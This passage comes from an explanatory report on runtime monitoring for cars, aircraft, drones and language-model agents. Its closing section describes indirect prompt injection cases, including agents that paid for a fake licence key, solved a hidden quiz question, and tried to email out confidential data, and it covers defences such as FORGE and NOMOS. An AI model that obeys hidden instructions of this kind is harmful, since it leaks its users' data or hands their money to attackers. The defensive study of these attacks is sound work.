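The order applies only after a crash. If a ghost wall stops a robotaxi for ten minutes without causing a collision, the company does not have to file a report. The order would not have revealed the school bus violations either, since Waymo reported no collisions. NHTSA can still demand information and investigate, as it did with Waymo, but it must first hear about the problem from someone else.

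The United States has no performance standards specifically for automated driving yet. In July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year project to collect data for such standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). A month earlier, it had withdrawn a proposed voluntary oversight programme, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

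#### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company responsible for how each authorised self-driving vehicle behaves. Companies must share safety information with the government, and withholding it or giving false information can be a crime. The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general, and lets inspectors investigate incidents without assigning blame. Many of the detailed duties depend on later regulations.

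The European Union's type-approval rules for automated driving already require manufacturers to have a safety management system and to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life.

The EU AI Act adds little to this directly. It classes many safety components as high-risk AI, but Article 2(2) exempts products covered by vehicle type-approval law from nearly all the duties that normally follow. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so those requirements could apply to cars later. They include resistance to inputs designed to make a model err, which can include altered road signs.

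### Do the rules cover interference with sensors?

Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components. Most of the threats listed in its annex involve servers, communication links, software or data, but some involve false satellite-positioning messages or manipulation of the data a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The list does not mention lasers, projected light or misleading signs. One manufacturer could reasonably treat a lidar attack as covered, while another could probably leave it out.

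| Law or regulation | Manipulation it covers |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Mainly electronics and networks, with a few examples involving sensors |
| UN Regulation 156 | Tampering with software updates |
| UN rules on automated driving | Safety-relevant events in general, including reportable cyber incidents |
| US crash-reporting order | None specifically, but crashes are reportable whatever their cause |
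| UK Automated Vehicles Act | None specifically, since the Act is about how safely the vehicle drives |
| EU AI Act | Inputs designed to mislead a model, but with little direct effect on type-approved cars |

Guidance on the UN rules for automated driving may narrow what companies report as a cyber incident. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which these reports would cover any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, one of the car's computers. A false laser pulse does not break into a computer, so a company might not report it as a cyber incident, although it would presumably have to report a serious crash that the pulse caused.

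NHTSA's voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance gives the clearest official description of the problem. It advises manufacturers to consider satellite spoofing, altered road signs, jamming and spoofing of lidar and radar, and blinding of cameras.

Technical standards fill in much of the detail that laws leave out. Four are especially relevant:

| Standard | What it contributes | Deliberate interference |
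|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | A way to find and reduce hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a detector that misses people in fog | Leaves attacks to security standards |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | A way to assess threats to a vehicle's electronics and to keep monitoring for new ones | Includes sensor attacks only if engineers identify them as threats |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Guidance on the safety of AI components, including training data and monitoring in use | Deals mainly with errors, not attackers |
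| UL 4600 | A list of what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should address, with measures to check its claims in use | Asks for a security plan but leaves the details to other standards |

This division of work makes sense for most problems. A safety engineer can estimate how often fog occurs, but not how often someone will attack. Security engineers know how to protect a computer network, but they may know little about how a neural network reacts to stripes.

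Safety engineers and security teams can both overlook interference with sensors. For example, the fence and the projected pattern described earlier mislead a stereo camera through the same weakness in its software. Under ISO 21448, safety engineers should look for hazards like the fence, but the projected pattern is an attack, so it belongs to the security team, whose standard concentrates on electronics. If each team assumes the other has dealt with the weakness, neither will test for it.

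No standard prevents a company from closing this gap. The company can state in its safety case what the car does when a camera misjudges a distance by 20 metres, whatever the cause, and its engineers can test that response with both fences and projectors.

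## Does the approach carry over to other deployed AI?

Runtime checks are workable in a car largely because driving meets four conditions:

1. Physical laws limit what true sensor data can look like. A car cannot jump sideways, and a solid wall hides what is behind it.
2. The car has several sensors that work in different ways.
3. Engineers can express most harms as distances and speeds.
4. Slowing down or stopping is usually safer than carrying on.

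Aircraft, drones and software agents each fail to meet at least one of them.

### An aircraft on a runway

Researchers at NASA and Boeing tested runtime monitoring on a system that steers an unmanned aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the line. A simple controller steers using those two estimates. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes two programs that work together on this system.

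SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) does its work before release. It runs the aircraft in a flight simulator under varied conditions and maps where taxiing succeeds and where it fails. It concentrates new runs near the boundary between the two, where an extra run adds the most information. R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) is a monitor that runs during operation. It checks rules written in temporal logic, and many of its thresholds come from SYSAI's results. The rules include these:

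- The aircraft taxis at less than 5 metres per second and never rolls backwards.
- The network's estimates neither freeze nor jump about.
- An aircraft far to the right of the centreline does not keep pointing further right for more than ten seconds.
- The steering does not swing back and forth.
- The camera image is bright enough, and nothing blocks an important part of it.

The ten-second allowance prevents false alarms from brief errors, but it also gives the aircraft time to drift. At 5 metres per second with its nose 10 degrees off course, an aircraft drifts 8.7 metres sideways in ten seconds. The team's safety limit in several tests was 40 feet (12 metres).

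With that limit, the system was reliable only from about 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. Earlier images were too dark, and afternoon images included the aircraft's shadow. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* later put the drop in performance at about 2 p.m., but its rule lets the system operate until 2:30 p.m.

Dirt on the lens was harmless in most places but risky near the horizon or the front wheel, so R2U2 responds only to dirt in those two areas, which avoids many false alarms. In the later paper, it can also switch to a second network that is less accurate overall but less sensitive to dirt. Another rule stops it from switching back and forth too often.

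These results come from simulated taxiing with faults, not attacks. Both networks use the same camera, so a light that blinded it would disable both. A false centreline projected onto the runway might satisfy every rule about the network's estimates. Those estimates would conflict with the satellite position, but He and Schumann do not treat the satellite position as verified either.

If no network is good enough, the aircraft can estimate its position from its earlier movement, or stop and contact a remote operator. It can stop only because it is on the ground. In flight, a fixed-wing aircraft needs forward speed to stay up. At 70 metres per second, with the nearest runway ten minutes away, it has to fly another 42 kilometres and then land, possibly without the failed sensor.

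In flight, the fallback must therefore be able to fly the aircraft. Aviation already has a standard for this arrangement, ASTM F3269, which resembles Simplex and relies on separately certified monitoring software. In cars, according to He and Schumann, such architectures are still at an early stage.

### Drones have less to spare

SAVIOR, the motion-model monitor described earlier, also worked on a drone, whose movements obey physical laws just as a car's do. But a drone has to lift its sensors and the battery that powers them. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of UAVs* (2021) lists limited energy and computing power as obstacles to using defences in practice. Computing power may be the smaller problem, since SAVIOR needed little of it.

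Some drones determine their location by satellite positioning alone. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) warned that attackers could crash or capture such drones, and that comparing satellite and inertial readings was too inaccurate to detect advanced spoofing.

The inertial estimate gets worse quickly because a drone has no wheels to measure its speed. If its estimate of its own tilt is wrong by 1 degree, the software mistakes a small part of gravity for sideways acceleration. After *t* seconds, the position error is about

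½ × 9.8 × tan 1° × *t*² ≈ 0.086*t*² metres.

That is 8.6 metres after ten seconds and 77 metres after 30. The car in the earlier example, which could measure its speed, was only 1.7 metres off after ten seconds.

*A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (2019) proposes that a drone under satellite spoofing fly out of the spoofing device's range within an "escape time", before its position error becomes too large. With a 1-degree tilt error and a tolerated position error of 20 metres, the drone would have about 15 seconds. Flying at 10 metres per second, it could escape in that time only if the edge of the device's range were less than 150 metres away.

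Drones also have less time to react. A car that loses its sensor data for a moment stays upright, but a quadcopter has to correct its tilt many times a second. *A Survey of Security in UAVs and FANETs* (2023) notes that jamming can disturb this stabilisation. If interference tilts a hovering drone by 10 degrees, the drone accelerates sideways at 1.7 m/s². In the 1.5 seconds that the car in an earlier example spent gathering evidence, the drone would move about two metres and still be speeding up. In *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024), interference with a drone's sensing could delay detection while the drone went more than 30 metres off course.

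For a drone, landing is the nearest equivalent to stopping a car. To land, the drone must measure its height and detect what is below it, and it may come down on a road or in a crowd. If the attacker wants to steal the drone, landing makes the theft easier.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) treats cars and drones as one problem and proposes the same kind of override for both. It also recommends that perception software report "unknown" when its confidence is low, so that later stages do not treat an uncertain detection as fact. This is sensible, but a drone still has to stay in the air after it receives an "unknown" report.

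### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A software agent built on a language model can use tools to read web pages, send emails or make payments. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The printed commands in the *CHAI* experiments exploited the same weakness through a camera.

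*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration using an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that people could not see but software could extract from the file. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, noticed something odd about the document but still solved all six questions.

Unlike laser attacks on cars, indirect prompt injection is already happening outside research. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google searched a public archive of web pages for hidden instructions and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor Forcepoint, a security company that ran its own search, found sophisticated campaigns.

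Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation page that told agents to pay $3 for a worthless licence key. The security company Zscaler ran its own agent on the page with 26 different language models, and four of them made the payment.

Physical laws don't help expose such a page, because a web page can contain any sentence. The agent also has no real equivalent of a second sensor, since the user's request and the attacker's text both reach the model as text. A trusted source for comparison can still help. In another Zscaler test, two models judged a fake cryptocurrency site to be genuine, but no model did when it also had the real site to compare.

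Harm is also harder to define outside driving. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses one rule language for cars, robots and agents that run code. A rule for a car can test whether the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres. A rule for a household robot that pours water needs a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. A rule for a code agent requires judging whether a command is destructive or a website is trustworthy. Any list will leave something out, whereas the 10-metre rule works even for vehicles its designers never thought of.

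The team tested the code agent with openly risky instructions, not hidden ones. The rules caught over 90% of the risky cases, but the team inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

### Enforcing written rules on an agent's actions

Since a monitor cannot reliably recognise a malicious sentence, many newer defences check what the agent is about to do. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that sits between the agent and its tools. It records which earlier events could have influenced each action. In their main example, it works as follows:

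1. A user asks the agent to summarise a supplier's document. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address.
2. The agent reads the document, which FORGE labels as untrusted.
3. The agent follows the instruction and opens a confidential file, which FORGE labels as sensitive.
4. The agent tries to send an email to the outside address. FORGE blocks the email because it depends on both files.

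The rule is

Deny(*a*) if ExternalSend(*a*) ∧ Tainted(*a*) ∧ HasSecret(*a*),

where *a* is the action and ∧ means "and". Anything that depends on a tainted event is also tainted, so the label survives if the agent rewrites or summarises the text. FORGE never has to work out that the document contains an attack. In a small test, an agent whose prompt told it not to leak data did so in all five trials, while FORGE prevented every leak. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) likewise advises against relying on prompts wherever designers can define a policy precisely enough to enforce it.

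If every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor's records are accurate, FORGE guarantees that the agent obeys the rules, but not that the rules are right.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn a company's written policy into rules, then checks the rules for defects before using them. Of the draft rules for an airline, 37% had structural defects. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else, which blocked the look-up tools it needed for authentication.

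Both teams used AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office software, with instructions hidden in the data that the agent reads. Their results are not comparable because they used different models and tasks.

| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four areas, GPT-4o | Repeating the user's request to the agent | 14.1% | 83.7% |
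| All four areas, GPT-4o | The same, with FORGE checking the origin of each action | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| All four areas, GPT-4o | The same, with FORGE blocking any important action after untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Banking, Gemma 4 | None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Banking, Gemma 4 | Progent, which writes a policy for each request | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| Banking, Gemma 4 | NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

The security measures make the agent less useful in both tests. Blocking every important action after the agent has read untrusted text stops slightly more attacks than checking origins, but it nearly halves the number of ordinary tasks completed.

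In the banking test, NOMOS allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or already paid. Progent did worse on requests that name no account, such as paying a bill "like last month", because its policy could not then restrict the recipient. But NOMOS also blocked the payment of a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill, just as an attacker's number would.

The 0.0% comes from 288 attack runs by the company that developed NOMOS. By the formula used earlier for accident-free miles, the true rate could be about 1%, even if all the runs were independent. In eight runs, the agent redirected a payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed. In the other three areas, up to 3.6% of attacks succeeded.

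Another approach, CaMeL, separates the agent's plan from the data it reads, so that injected text cannot change the plan. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed plans work poorly for long tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can choose its next step. Their system checks each action as the agent proposes it. However, a language model supplies some of the facts for the check, such as whether a value came from an untrusted source, and hidden text might influence those answers. Palumbo and colleagues note that adaptive attackers can often bypass existing defences for agents.

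Agents have one advantage over cars in that refusing an action is usually a good fallback. A moving car needs distance to stop, but a monitor can hold an email for a day while a person decides whether to send it. The monitor has to refuse before the agent acts, because some actions, such as payments, may not be reversible. Refusing can also leave a task half done, for example with a flight booked but no hotel. Some of the hidden instructions that Google found were meant to stop agents from working, so in those cases a refusal may help the attacker.

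### What designers use instead

The table rates each system against the four conditions. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and on how such systems generally work.

| Condition | Car | Aircraft | Drone | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical laws limit false data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several independent sensors | Usually | Usually, but the runway system relied mainly on one camera | Often too few | Rarely |
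| Harm is a distance or speed | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Stopping is safer than continuing | Usually | Only on the ground | Sometimes | Usually, if it comes before the action |

Aircraft can't stop safely in flight, so their designers need a trusted fallback program that can keep the aircraft flying. Such a program is much harder to verify than one that only brakes. Drones often have neither spare sensors nor a safe place to stop, so their designers rely more on models of the drone's motion and on moving the drone away from the interference before its position error grows too large.

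Software agents lack the first three conditions. Their designers replace physical laws and independent sensors with records of where data came from, and safe distances with lists of permitted actions. These records are a weaker test than physical laws because a genuine bill and a forged one can arrive in the same inbox.
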